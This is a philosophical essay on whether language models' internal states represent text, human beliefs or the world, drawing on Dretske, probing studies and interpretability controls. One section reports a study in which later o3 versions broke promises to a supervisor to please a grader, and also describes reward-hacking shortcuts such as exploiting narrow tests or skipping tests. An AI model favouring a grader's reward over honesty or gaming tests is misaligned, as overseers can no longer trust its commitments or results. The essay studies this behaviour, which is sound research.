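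It also avoids the charge of circularity, since the description mentions only activations and weights. A goat's pattern can belong to the cluster too, which leaves room for error. But overlap comes in degrees, so researchers have to decide how much is enough. If they set the boundary to include cows and exclude horses, or define the state as whatever direction a probe trained on cow labels picks out, the definition becomes circular again. They can use labels to find a cluster, as long as they define the state by its overlaps and outgoing weights.

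Training creates a harder problem because the space changes. Soubki and colleagues warn that a trait's direction may rotate as a model learns, so tracking the trait could require finding the direction again at each stage. They avoided this by freezing the layers they measured, which they admit may be impractical in realistic training. If researchers find the direction again by looking for whatever now indicates cows, they are using Litch's third definition.

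Biologists partly solve a similar problem by classifying traits by descent. They count a penguin's flippers as the same type of limb as the forelimbs of its flying ancestors, even though the two look and work very differently. Each training step usually changes a network only slightly, so researchers who save enough copies could match each cluster with its nearest successor without using labels. Sometimes a cluster will split, as when the vectors for numbers in the addition task separated into odd and even. Both halves then share the history before the split, so only what happened afterward could give them different functions.

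## Which correlated feature is represented: shortcut, text or world

At the farmer's gate, the activation h is high when the picture contains a horn-shaped outline, when a cow is in the yard, and when the farmer has labelled the picture 1. During training all three occurred together, and h came to control the motor. If that history gives h a content, something in it must determine which of the three h represents.

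According to learning-history accounts, a state is about the correlate that explains why training reinforced it. Williams (2025) illustrates the idea with frogs in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Frogs snap at little black flying things, and evolution kept this habit because the things were usually flies, or at least nutritious, not because they were little and black. A frog that catches something else of the same size and colour has therefore failed. Williams takes this approach from Shea and uses it to decide what counts as success, which limits what a system's internal states can be about.

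To apply the rule, we can ask what would have happened if the correlated features had not occurred together. Suppose a picture of a goat appears near the end of the gate's training. Its horns make the output about 1, but the farmer has labelled it 0, so the error is −1 and the next step lowers both w₁ and v. Horns without a cow would have weakened h's control of the motor, so horns alone don't explain why that control grew. But now suppose the farmer labels the goat 1 by mistake. The error is about 0, so the weights barely change. The reasoning that favoured cows over horns therefore also seems to favour labels over cows.

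Someone who thinks h represents cows can reply that the labels need explaining too. The farmer labelled certain pictures 1 because they showed cows, and a few careless mistakes wouldn't change what h responds to. If the farmer labels a random 2% of the cows 0, the output for a cow settles near 0.98 instead of 1, and h still picks out the cows, because nothing in the pictures predicts the mistakes. Systematic mistakes can change what h responds to. If the farmer labels every brown cow 0, and the gate has a colour detector, training will produce a gate that shuts out brown cows. We then have to explain the final weights by what the farmer calls a cow rather than by what is a cow.

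### Tanks, X-rays and coins

AI researchers have for decades told a story about an army that trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted the test photographs correctly but failed in use. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and the ones without from sunny days, so the network had learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The story may be a legend, since the details vary between tellings and nobody seems to have found a record of the experiment.

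*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a documented case of a network that was trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 10 of 100 from another do. A network that labels every X-ray from the first hospital as pneumonia and every X-ray from the second as clear will classify 170 of the 200 correctly, without any information about the lungs.

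The rule implies, somewhat awkwardly, that the network in the tank story represented tanks, though people usually say it learned brightness instead. Suppose that one unit is highly active for dark pictures and makes the network answer "tank". It gained control in the same way as the brightness detector in the earlier calculation with shape and brightness. But a dark picture without a tank would have produced a large error, and the next training step would have weakened the unit's control. The unit picked out the right pictures by their brightness, but doing so reduced the loss because those pictures contained tanks. By the reasoning about the frog, then, the unit is about tanks, and it misrepresents whenever it responds to a cloudy sky with no tank below.

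Philosophers disagree about the frog for much the same reason. Millikan holds that the frog's state is about food, because food explains why the state was useful to the frog's ancestors. Neander holds that it is about something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system can detect. On Neander's approach, the tank detector correctly represents a dark picture and then gives the wrong answer. In a network with several layers, both descriptions could be right about different units, with an early unit representing brightness and a later one tanks.

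The hospital and the disease did not match on 30 of the invented X-rays, so the training record contains evidence about which of them mattered. Sometimes there is no such evidence. Højmark and colleagues also mention a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

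The philosopher Elliott Sober used a toy to show that selection can depend on only one of two features that always occur together. The toy sorts balls through a series of sieves, and only the green balls are small enough to reach the bottom. We know how sieves work, so we can tell that they select for size and not colour. Similarly, we know that the game gives points for touching the coin, so a run to the right-hand end without a coin would have earned nothing. It seems to follow that the coin explains the reinforcement and that the program's states are about the coin.

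But a state also has to carry information about its content, and even in the weak sense it does so only if it makes that content more likely. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the probability of its being there was already 1 and no state could raise it. The program's states could carry information about things that varied, such as how far away the end was, but not about whether the coin was there. If half of the tank detector's training photographs contained tanks, and all of the dark ones did, then a state that responded to darkness did make a tank more likely. A learning-history account can therefore exclude the coin's position from the content, but it can't exclude tanks in the same way.

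It may also be unable to distinguish "tank" from "tank under a cloudy sky". No photograph showed a tank without a cloudy sky, and the person labelling the pictures didn't have to consider the difference. In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a network's contents don't match human concepts. A content that combines tanks with the weather would be a simple example.

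### When Poland moves its capital

A language model's states correlate with patterns in text, with what the people who wrote the text believed, and with the world those beliefs were about. Williams describes an experiment in which a model had to name the capital of Poland. Partway through, the model added a vector to its activations and then answered "Warsaw". Without the addition, it would have answered "Poland". Researchers then added the same vector when the model was processing other countries, which tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases.

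The vector seems to correspond to the relation between a country and its capital, but it also corresponds to a relation between words, because people who write about Poland often mention Warsaw. The researchers' changes to the activations show that the model uses the vector, but not which correspondence accounts for its success.

Williams argues that which correlated feature a network represents depends on what counts as success. In Williams's imaginary case, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. The model, which hasn't been retrained, also answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to give the most likely next word.

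Williams chooses between the tasks by looking at what training stabilised. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the word that actually came next. It would reinforce the most likely continuation even if that continuation were false, so "Warsaw" is still a success for a model with only this training. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as rewards. Since people can reject a reply because it is false, Williams thinks this training can give a model the task of answering truthfully, in which case "Warsaw" is a failure.

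Another possibility is that the model's task is to give answers its raters accept. The table compares the standards and adds a case in which a model continues a text by someone who knows little geography. The raters in the table check Australia's capital but haven't heard about the move to Kraków.

| Answer | Likely text? | Acceptable to raters? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw", before the move | Yes | Yes | Yes |
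| "Warsaw", after the move but before the news | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Sydney", in a text by someone who knows little geography | Yes | No | No |

Ordinary training includes cases like Sydney, which distinguish likely text from the other standards. It is harder to find cases in which all the raters are mistaken, because the people running the training would usually be mistaken too.

Knowing the model's task doesn't settle what its internal states are about. To predict the word "Sydney" in the geographer's bad essay, a model might first work out that the capital is Canberra and then adjust its answer to suit the writer, or it might rely only on which words tend to occur together. Williams proposes altering a layer's activations to match more closely either the real relation between countries and capitals or the co-occurrence of words, and seeing which change improves the model's performance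 more. Countries such as Australia and Nigeria would be useful test cases, because writers may mention Sydney and Lagos more often than the capitals, Canberra and Abuja. For a model that has only been pre-trained, "performance" should mean predicting what people write, even when they are wrong.

An experiment from 2023 comes fairly close to testing whether models rely on a correspondence with the world or with text. The researchers trained probes to read a city's location from the activations of two pre-trained models. When they shifted the activations away from the city's true location, the models became much worse at naming its country. Shifting them towards the true location helped only a little. But as Williams points out, the researchers scored the answers by whether they were true, and didn't vary how well the activations matched the co-occurrence of words. So the result doesn't show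 which correspondence the models relied on.

### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the immediate function of a language model is to predict the next token, and that success at this depends only on text. They argue that predicting tokens can also serve an ultimate function, such as describing the world accurately. The clearest source of such functions they give is post-training.

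They imagine judges who compare pairs of replies and always prefer the one that contains more truths and fewer falsehoods. A method called direct preference optimisation then trains the model on these choices. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β(a − b))

Here a is the logarithm of the factor by which the preferred reply's probability has changed since this training began, and b is the same for the rejected reply. The function σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. At the start, a and b are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and the preferred reply becomes twice as probable while the rejected reply becomes half as probable, the loss falls to 0.22.

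According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this process selects internal states because they carry information about the world that helps the model produce true replies. Carrying that information becomes the states' function, and they misrepresent when they fail to do it. The model needn't be very accurate, since a state can have this function and often fail at it. They think that training a model to be helpful or harmless can have a similar effect, because whether advice helps somebody depends on more than the words. *Are language models rational?* (2024) applies a related argument to belief. A model that has only been through pre-training might represent things without believing them, but fine-tuning can make truth part of the standard its states must meet.

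Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model has content. People wonder whether language models mean anything because the models perform so well, and most of that performance comes from pre-training. GPT-3, for instance, outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks. Grindrod thinks it would be odd if a relatively small adjustment, of a kind engineers had used for years, turned meaningless states into meaningful ones.

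Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and content are separate. Some simple organisms have internal states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without any. They add that even a little further training could introduce a new standard of success. They have a point, because the learning-history account doesn't make content depend on the size of a change. Grindrod's premise has also weakened since 2024 because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in their later post, fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

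Post-training also fits Dretske's account of recruitment better than pre-training does. A rat's inner state indicated the light before that state gained control of the lever, whereas pre-training builds indicators and gives them control at the same time. By the time post-training begins, many indicators already exist. If a state already correlates with true statements, and preference training gives it more control over replies because of that correlation, its history looks much like the rat's.

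But this defence limits the conclusion, which Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves restrict to domains where training emphasised accuracy. A model may have states that correlate with thousands of facts about medieval coins even though no judge ever compared two replies about coins. One could say that training reinforced a general tendency to use factual states when answering questions. The coin states would then share in the function, provided they feed into the same mechanism. Otherwise, a model's state for Warsaw might be about the city while its state for an obscure coin was only about text.

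### The argument from pre-training

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can be enough by itself. There are many more ways to describe the world than there are states of the world. Suppose a text could name any of 200 capitals in any of 1,000 phrasings. A model that memorised every combination would need 200,000 items, but one that stored the capitals and the phrasings separately would need only 1,200. Training therefore favours states that correspond to whatever produced the text, because they let the model predict more text while storing less.

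Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board. A new disc turns over any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, so a disc can change sides many times. The transcripts list only the squares where the players put their discs, so to know which moves are legal, one has to work out who holds each square.

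Researchers found directions in Othello-GPT's activations that correspond to whether a square is empty, belongs to the player about to move or belongs to the opponent. When they changed the activations to switch a disc from one player to the other, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. So the model uses information about the board in its activations to predict moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that these activation patterns formed because they helped the model predict legal moves. They conclude that the patterns have the function of tracking the board, and are wrong when they don't match it.

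Othello-GPT shows that a model trained on transcripts can learn more than which moves tend to follow which. It is less clear whether its states are about anything beyond the transcripts. The list of moves determines the board, and if a program generated the games, there was no board apart from the one the list implies. When a real game is recorded perfectly, the real board always matches the implied one, so training can't favour a state that tracks one over a state that tracks the other. If someone wrote down the wrong square, the two boards would differ, and the real one would better predict the remaining moves. Training on enough faulty records could therefore favour a state that corrected for the errors.

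Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are a special case. Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, while ordinary text describes a messy world, often wrongly. They therefore expect pre-training to produce states about the world only in some areas.

They also suggest that a model can acquire a new standard of success from examples in its prompt. In one experiment, models received a few colour words paired with numerical colour values, such as "cyan" with 0, 100, 100, and then produced values for other words. Those values are right only if they match the colours. On this view, processing the examples selects activations that suit the task. But this selection is much weaker than training, because the weights don't change and nothing remains once the prompt is gone.

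Grindrod doubts that pre-training can supply functions that involve the world, and gives the example of an elaborate artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A model could presumably learn to predict text in this language through exactly the same training procedure. The procedure alone therefore doesn't guarantee a connection with the world. But the connection may still exist when the text is about the world, because the rule concerns what explains the reinforcement, which depends on the text as well as the procedure. The patterns in Grindrod's language would come from its grammar or its designer, whereas some patterns in English text come from facts about the world, such as where Poland's government is located.

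Grindrod holds that a model's words can be meaningful even if its internal states are not. "Warsaw" already refers to a city in the language the model's users speak, and the model may be able to use the word with that meaning by taking part in the same linguistic practice. If so, the model could say something false about Warsaw even though none of its internal states misrepresents the city.

### Facts and what people believe about them

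*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, accepts the requirement of a history of selection but uses it to object to these arguments. It concludes that a pre-trained model's activations represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of the model's outputs. On this view, neither kind of training makes the activations represent the world.

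The calculation for pre-training supports this. Once the text is fixed, nothing else about the world affects how the weights change. If an essay gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, training makes "Sydney" more probable in that context, just as it would if the essay were right. The word vectors Karkada and colleagues calculated directly from word counts did nearly as well on analogies as those word2vec learned, so for those models the world seems to explain little beyond what the counts already explain.

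The same reasoning applies to preference training. The loss depends on which reply the judges preferred and contains no term for truth. If they preferred a false reply, a and b would trade places. Suppose judges check 1,000 replies. In 950 cases the popular belief is true, and in the other 50 it is a misconception that the judges share. A model that always gives the popular belief will please them 1,000 times, and one that always gives the truth will please them 950 times. If training is sensitive to the difference, it will favour popular belief, because the judges' beliefs explain every reward and the facts explain only 950 of them.

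Cojocariu (2026) makes a related criticism in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, arguing that theories that base content on selection became credible because they were applied to animals that had to find food and escape from predators. Language models are instead selected for producing suitable language, and their connection with the world comes from human raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also learn about ancient cities and quarks through other people's words. But Cojocariu's criticism is about selection as well as information, and a historian who acts on false claims about an ancient city can at least suffer the consequences.

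If the argument from text relies only on what comes last in the causal chain, it also implies that a frog's state is only about nutrients in its gut, because once the frog has absorbed them, it no longer matters that they came from a fly. Few people accept that conclusion. We often explain a pattern by an earlier cause because that cause accounts for it. Most writers name Warsaw as Poland's capital because it is the capital. If the capital had always been Kraków, they would have written "Kraków" and the weights would have been different.

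Beliefs may still explain more than facts do, because they also account for people's mistakes. The case for facts is strongest where no individual's beliefs would be enough. Williams describes work in which researchers used probes to read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from language models' activations, including some that were missing from the material the researchers supplied. A model could have assembled the map from thousands of texts that each mentioned a few places, without any writer knowing all of it. The model's arrangement of places would then match the geography better than it matched anyone's beliefs. But it might also match the statistics of place names, so Williams wants an experiment that separates geography from those statistics.

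Even if the states represent only beliefs, that might not matter much in practice. The ICML paper argues that a model can be competent about the world, at least as far as understanding goes, without having states directed at the world. If engineers' beliefs about bridges are mostly true, a model that represents those beliefs could help someone build a bridge. Its output would differ from that of a model that represents bridges themselves mainly in cases where the engineers are wrong.

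*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a model's function depends on how people use it, not on its training history. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, even if training only taught it to predict text. The function of each part is whatever it contributes to answering those questions. The designers needn't know what the parts do, just as the Romans didn't know about the mineral structures that made their concrete last in seawater. On this view, "Warsaw" is plainly a mistake after Poland's capital moves.

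This proposal suits researchers who want to know why a model fails at its current task. But one company might use a trained model to answer questions while another uses the same model to write fiction, and its states would then differ in function even where its weights and activations were identical. This kind of function also couldn't help explain the weights, because people start using the model after training has set them. The proposal therefore gives up the part of Dretske's account that was meant to make content explanatory.

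### Truth or the grader's approval

Reinforcement learning can greatly widen the gap between being right and seeming right, because a grader's score determines how the weights change. In the tests already mentioned, which Højmark and colleagues published in July 2026, later versions of OpenAI's o3 model sided more with the grader.

One version of the model was asked for a random odd number when stray data suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. It reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. But models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test, so the researchers looked for a way to change a model's beliefs without using the prompt.

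They wrote fictional news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and trained two copies of the same model on them. In one experiment, one copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and found that it couldn't finish its task without it. The researchers' measure was

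gap = rate of broken promises if the grader wants the task finished − rate if the grader wants honesty

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives the figures for two versions of o3 from the same training run, before any safety training.

| Version | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

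Comparing the copies matters because one copy's behaviour would be hard to interpret. If a model breaks more promises after reading that the grader wants tasks finished, it may be acting as if everyone wants this. Here the grader and the company's leadership wanted different things, so the model could follow only one of them.

The researchers also used harmless preferences about code style. The model again increasingly favoured the grader, including over an invented European regulation. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. The size of the shift toward the grader varied between tests. As a check, the researchers applied their method to an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and to a version of it that others had trained to cheat. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

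By the learning-history rule, this kind of training selects for approval first, because it reinforces untrue replies that the grader approves of and doesn't reinforce true replies that the grader dislikes. Truth explains the reinforcement only where graders approve of replies because they are true. But the experiment measured whom the model sided with when the grader and the developers disagreed, not whether the model's states about capitals, for example, had come to represent the grader's opinions about capitals.

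Training for approval can select for states that represent the world correctly, while also teaching the model to give wrong answers when those are rewarded. A model trained to please a grader who knows geography benefits from having one state that tracks the capital and another that tracks what the grader wants. If the grader then starts to reward false answers, a change in the second state can change the reply without affecting the first. The late version of o3 seems to have worked somewhat like this with promises, since its reasoning sometimes mentioned the conflict before it did what it predicted the grader would reward. The state that tracks the grader is also about the world, and it can be false. It presumably was false in these experiments, because the researchers had invented the graders' preferences.

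### Rewards from tests and proofs

Some rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion of the reply. When a model learns to program, for example, a computer can run its code and check the results. People choose the tests, but whether the code produces the right output doesn't depend on what they expected. Cojocariu's complaint about a borrowed connection with the world therefore has less force here.

A test can still reward a shortcut. Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and the tests use the pairs (3, 5), (2, 9) and (4, 7). Code that always returns the second number passes every test, because the larger number is always second, just as the coin was always at the right-hand end. That code would fail on the pair (8, 1). The engineers know they meant "larger", but until they add such a test, code that returns the larger number earns the same reward as code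 that returns the second.

Other shortcuts exploit the way the tests run. Højmark and colleagues mention that a model might always mark difficult tests to be skipped. Such a model could have learned a simple habit and have no state that represents the grader. So even when a program does the grading, training selects for passing the tests, and for correct code only as far as the tests require it.

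Approval and truth diverge less often for formal proofs. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so a proof that passes is valid unless the checker has a fault. Training that rewards the checker's approval therefore almost always rewards validity too. The main remaining gap is between the formal statement and what people meant by it, since a model can validly prove a statement that someone has written down wrongly.

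It is harder to say what such training would make a model's states about. The number 17 is prime in every possible situation, so the probability that it is prime is 1 whatever state the model is in. Every state therefore indicates that 17 is prime by Dretske's strict definition, while none does by the weaker definition, because no state can make it more likely. Neither definition can connect a particular state with a particular theorem.

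Training can connect a state with something that varies, such as whether the line the model has just written follows from the lines before it. A state that occurred after valid steps would help the model get its proofs accepted, and training could reinforce it for that reason. By the learning-history rule, the state would be about the validity of those steps, and it would misrepresent if it occurred after an invalid step. The steps are text, so in this case a state can be about text and about exactly what the training was meant to reward.

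## Statistical descriptions that leave out history

Anyone using a learning-history account to work out what a state is about needs to know what happened in training, and often nobody outside the company that trained the model can find out. Many companies release a model's weights but not its training text. Researchers can still run the model, record its activations and see what they correlate with. Some philosophers think present facts of this kind are enough to determine content, and that history only explains how those facts came about.

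### Three measurements of one layer

Suppose a small network controls the heater in the farmer's barn. The barn is equally often at 5, 10, 15 and 20°C, and the farmer wants the heater on at 5 and 10. The hidden layer has two units, and the table shows two ways their activations might depend on the temperature.

| Temperature | Heater | Ordered layer | Scrambled layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | on | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
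| 10°C | on | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 15°C | off | (2, 2) | (1, 0) |
| 20°C | off | (3, 3) | (0, 1) |

Mutual information measures how much the activations reduce our uncertainty about some feature. If T is the feature and R is the pattern of activations, then

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T), the uncertainty about the feature before we see the pattern, is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains after we see the pattern. Here T is whether the barn is cold enough to need heating. Both answers are equally likely, so H(T) is 1 bit. In either layer, each pattern occurs at only one temperature, so H(T | R) is 0 and both layers carry 1 bit of information about cold.

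Decodability depends on the probe as well as the layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. It can classify all four temperatures correctly in the ordered layer but at most three in the scrambled layer, where the two cold patterns sit at opposite corners of a square and no straight line separates them from the other two. A probe with a hidden layer can classify all four correctly even in the scrambled layer.

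Structural similarity compares the difference in degrees between two temperatures with the distance between their patterns. Across the six pairs of temperatures, the correlation is 1 in the ordered layer and −0.63 in the scrambled one, where the pattern for 5°C is closer to the pattern for 20°C than to the pattern for 10°C.

Researchers disagree about which probe to use. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing should estimate the mutual information between a representation R and a linguistic property T. A probe's errors set an upper limit on H(T | R), the uncertainty about T that remains once R is known, and so a lower limit on the mutual information. A more accurate probe gives a tighter limit, so they recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. By that standard, the scrambled layer is as good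 as the ordered one because it carries the same information about T.

### The case for present statistics

Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) bases a theory of reference on mutual information. Roughly, a state represents whichever of its possible causes it carries most information about. The state need only carry more information about that cause than about the others, so it can sometimes occur when that cause is absent. Usher's *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics* (2004) adds that misrepresentation needn't involve a malfunction. Brains are noisy, and a noisy system that categorizes things will sometimes miscategorize them.

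The theory handles false alarms well, which were a problem for Dretske's strict definition of indication. Suppose that over a season an animal's alarm state occurs for all 10 of the snakes that pass and for 90 of 900 gusts of wind. Usher compares how likely each thing is to trigger the state, which is 1 for a snake and 0.1 for a gust. The state therefore represents snakes, even though wind causes 90 of its 100 occurrences, and those 90 are errors.

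In *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) developed a similar theory for neurons. As *Informational Theories of Content and Mental* summarises it, the dependence must hold in both directions. An observer can present things to the animal and see how often the state follows, but the animal has only the state and must rely on how probable that state makes each thing. In the example, the alarm raises the probability of a snake from about 1% to 10% and lowers that of wind from 99% to 90%, so both directions favour snakes.

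Usher also offers a case against historical theories. Researchers trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs, and some neurons came to respond to cats. The researchers then changed the task, and some of these neurons came to respond instead to a property Usher describes as having long legs. Usher thinks a historical theory implies that these neurons still represent cats, because their history mostly involved cats. If the theory's defenders say that only the latest training counts, Usher replies that they are relying on what the neurons respond to now. But defenders can also count the latest training because it gave the neurons their present influence on the monkey's choices, so the case fits both historical theories and theories that leave out history.

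The philosopher Paul Churchland held that the content of an activation pattern depends on its position in activation space relative to the network's other patterns. Two networks with different numbers of units can then share a concept if their patterns are arranged alike. One objection, which Usher takes from Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, is that these relations change as people learn, while the contents of their concepts are supposed to stay the same. A child who learns that whales are mammals may start to group them with cows, but was thinking about whales before that too.

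Geometry can also fail to determine content. If we reverse the ordered layer so that 5°C produces (3, 3) and 20°C produces (0, 0), every distance stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the distances alone whether (3, 3) is about a cold barn or a warm one. Real domains are less regular than four evenly spaced temperatures, and an irregular arrangement may match the world in only one way. Even then, something else has to make the pattern about this barn rather than another barn with the same temperatures.

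Gerard O'Brien, another philosopher, uses a resemblance theory to challenge Dretske on the thermostat. He distinguishes the temperature's causal effect on the metal strip from the correspondence between the temperature and the strip's curvature, which increases as the room cools. If a strip got hotter and colder but kept its shape, the temperature would still affect it, but it could never close the switch. If the curvature matched the temperature without the temperature causing it, the heater would still come on at the right times. O'Brien concludes that the correspondence, not the causal relation, explains what the thermostat can do.

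This is a good explanation of why the thermostat works tonight, but it conflicts with Dretske less than it seems to. Dretske defined indication by a probability, so a curvature that always matches the temperature indicates it, whatever the reason for the match. The engineer presumably chose the strip because its curvature matched the temperature, so the match in the factory helps explain the wiring. The match tonight explains why that wiring still keeps the house warm, which it would no longer do if the strip had since gone stiff.

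Anyone with the network can measure its present statistics without training records, and these statistics help to predict what it will do next. If the barn network's output unit only adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, a linear probe does the same kind of calculation. The farmer can therefore infer from the probe's failure on the scrambled layer that this layer can't run the heater properly. The farmer couldn't have inferred this from the mutual information, which is a full bit.

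### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has no learning history. If a measurement gives as high a value for it as for a trained network, the measurement can't be detecting anything that training produced.

Mutual information fails this test almost completely. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same final state in a standard transformer. This is true when the weights are random, and it remains true under gradient descent. The proof assumes smooth functions and exact arithmetic, but they also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six existing models. So the final state identifies the whole prompt before the network has learned anything, and H(T | R) is zero from the start for any feature that the text determines. Training cannot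 add information either, because, as Pimentel and colleagues point out, processing a sentence never yields more information about a feature than the sentence contained.

Decodability does better, but less so than one might hope. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising individual words and memorising the tag for each. They defined

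selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer hardly improved accuracy on parts of speech, but made the probe much better at memorising random tags.

They also tested layers with random weights, using ELMo's trained vectors for single words as input. The table gives the results for the simplest probes. The last column is for a harder task, finding which other word in the sentence each word depends on.

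| Layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity | Links between words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 | 79.9% |
| First trained layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 89.7% |
| Second trained layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 84.5% |

A probe predicted parts of speech only 0.3 points more accurately from the second trained layer than from the untrained one. Most words are usually the same part of speech, so a probe can do well just by recognising the word, and random layers preserve the word's identity. The gap is larger for links between words, which depend more on the rest of the sentence.

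Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to states from a model's step-by-step reasoning. The probes predict which of these states will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe might be detecting only a state's position. To test this, the researchers compared the real probes with control probes whose labels were shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that a state genuinely encodes the feature. That may be right, but the untrained layers had a selectivity of 20.6, so high selectivity doesn't show that the layer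 under study learned to encode it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each pattern of activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set, so researchers don't have to choose a feature in advance. They then ask a language model to describe the text that activates each direction, and score the description by how well it predicts whether new text will activate it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights, and again after replacing the weights with random numbers. Scores were similar for the trained and randomized models, but much lower in a control that gave a word a new random vector every time it occurred.

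The features differed between the trained and randomised models. One direction in a randomised model responded to "Stark", whether in Starkville, in Tony Stark or in the name of a company. Heap and colleagues measured this narrowness by the entropy of a feature's activity across tokens, which is 0 bits if the feature responds to only one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy stayed low in the randomised models but rose in the later layers of the trained ones, where features responded to a wider range of related words. Entropy can therefore be used to distinguish the networks, although the usual scores can't.

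The autoencoder can also produce misleading results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied trained language models but fixed part of each autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as ordinary ones on how interpretable their features were (0.87 against 0.90) and on picking out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better when used to edit a model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). On synthetic data with known features, ordinary autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation, but three of the four designs found only 7 to 9% of the features. A good reconstruction of a network's activations is therefore weak evidence about which features the network has.

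### Adding present use

A defender of present statistics can reply that a state must not only carry information about a feature but also be used, so that altering the state changes the output as a change in the feature would. This condition depends only on what the network does now, and it seems to exclude most of the false positives. A randomised model may have a direction that responds to "Stark", but its predictions are useless whatever the text is about.

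Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this condition in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their language models had to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. A model could check whether the two names come in the same order the second time and choose the name accordingly. To find out whether a model used this method, the researchers trained a map to pick out the part of the activations that supposedly stores the order of the names. They then replaced this part with the corresponding part from another sentence and checked whether the model gave the answer that the method implies.

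With a complicated enough map, the test succeeded 100% of the time in models with random weights. It also worked in small trained models that had never learned the task. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any method, some map will match the two. The network's states identify the whole input, so a powerful enough map can do the computation attributed to the network, by finding a change to the states that produces whatever output the method requires.

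Linear maps gave a much more believable result. In a model with 410 million weights, they came close to perfect only at the end of training, and their success followed a similar course to the model's own. So the present-use condition removes these false positives, provided that researchers also limit the map. Limiting maps to linear ones makes sense because a network's next layer starts by taking weighted sums, and a linear map finds what those sums can use. But some networks seem to store information in other ways, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled point between a map too simple to find it and one powerful enough to find anything. Requiring that the network can do the task also helps, although this doesn't show which method the network uses.

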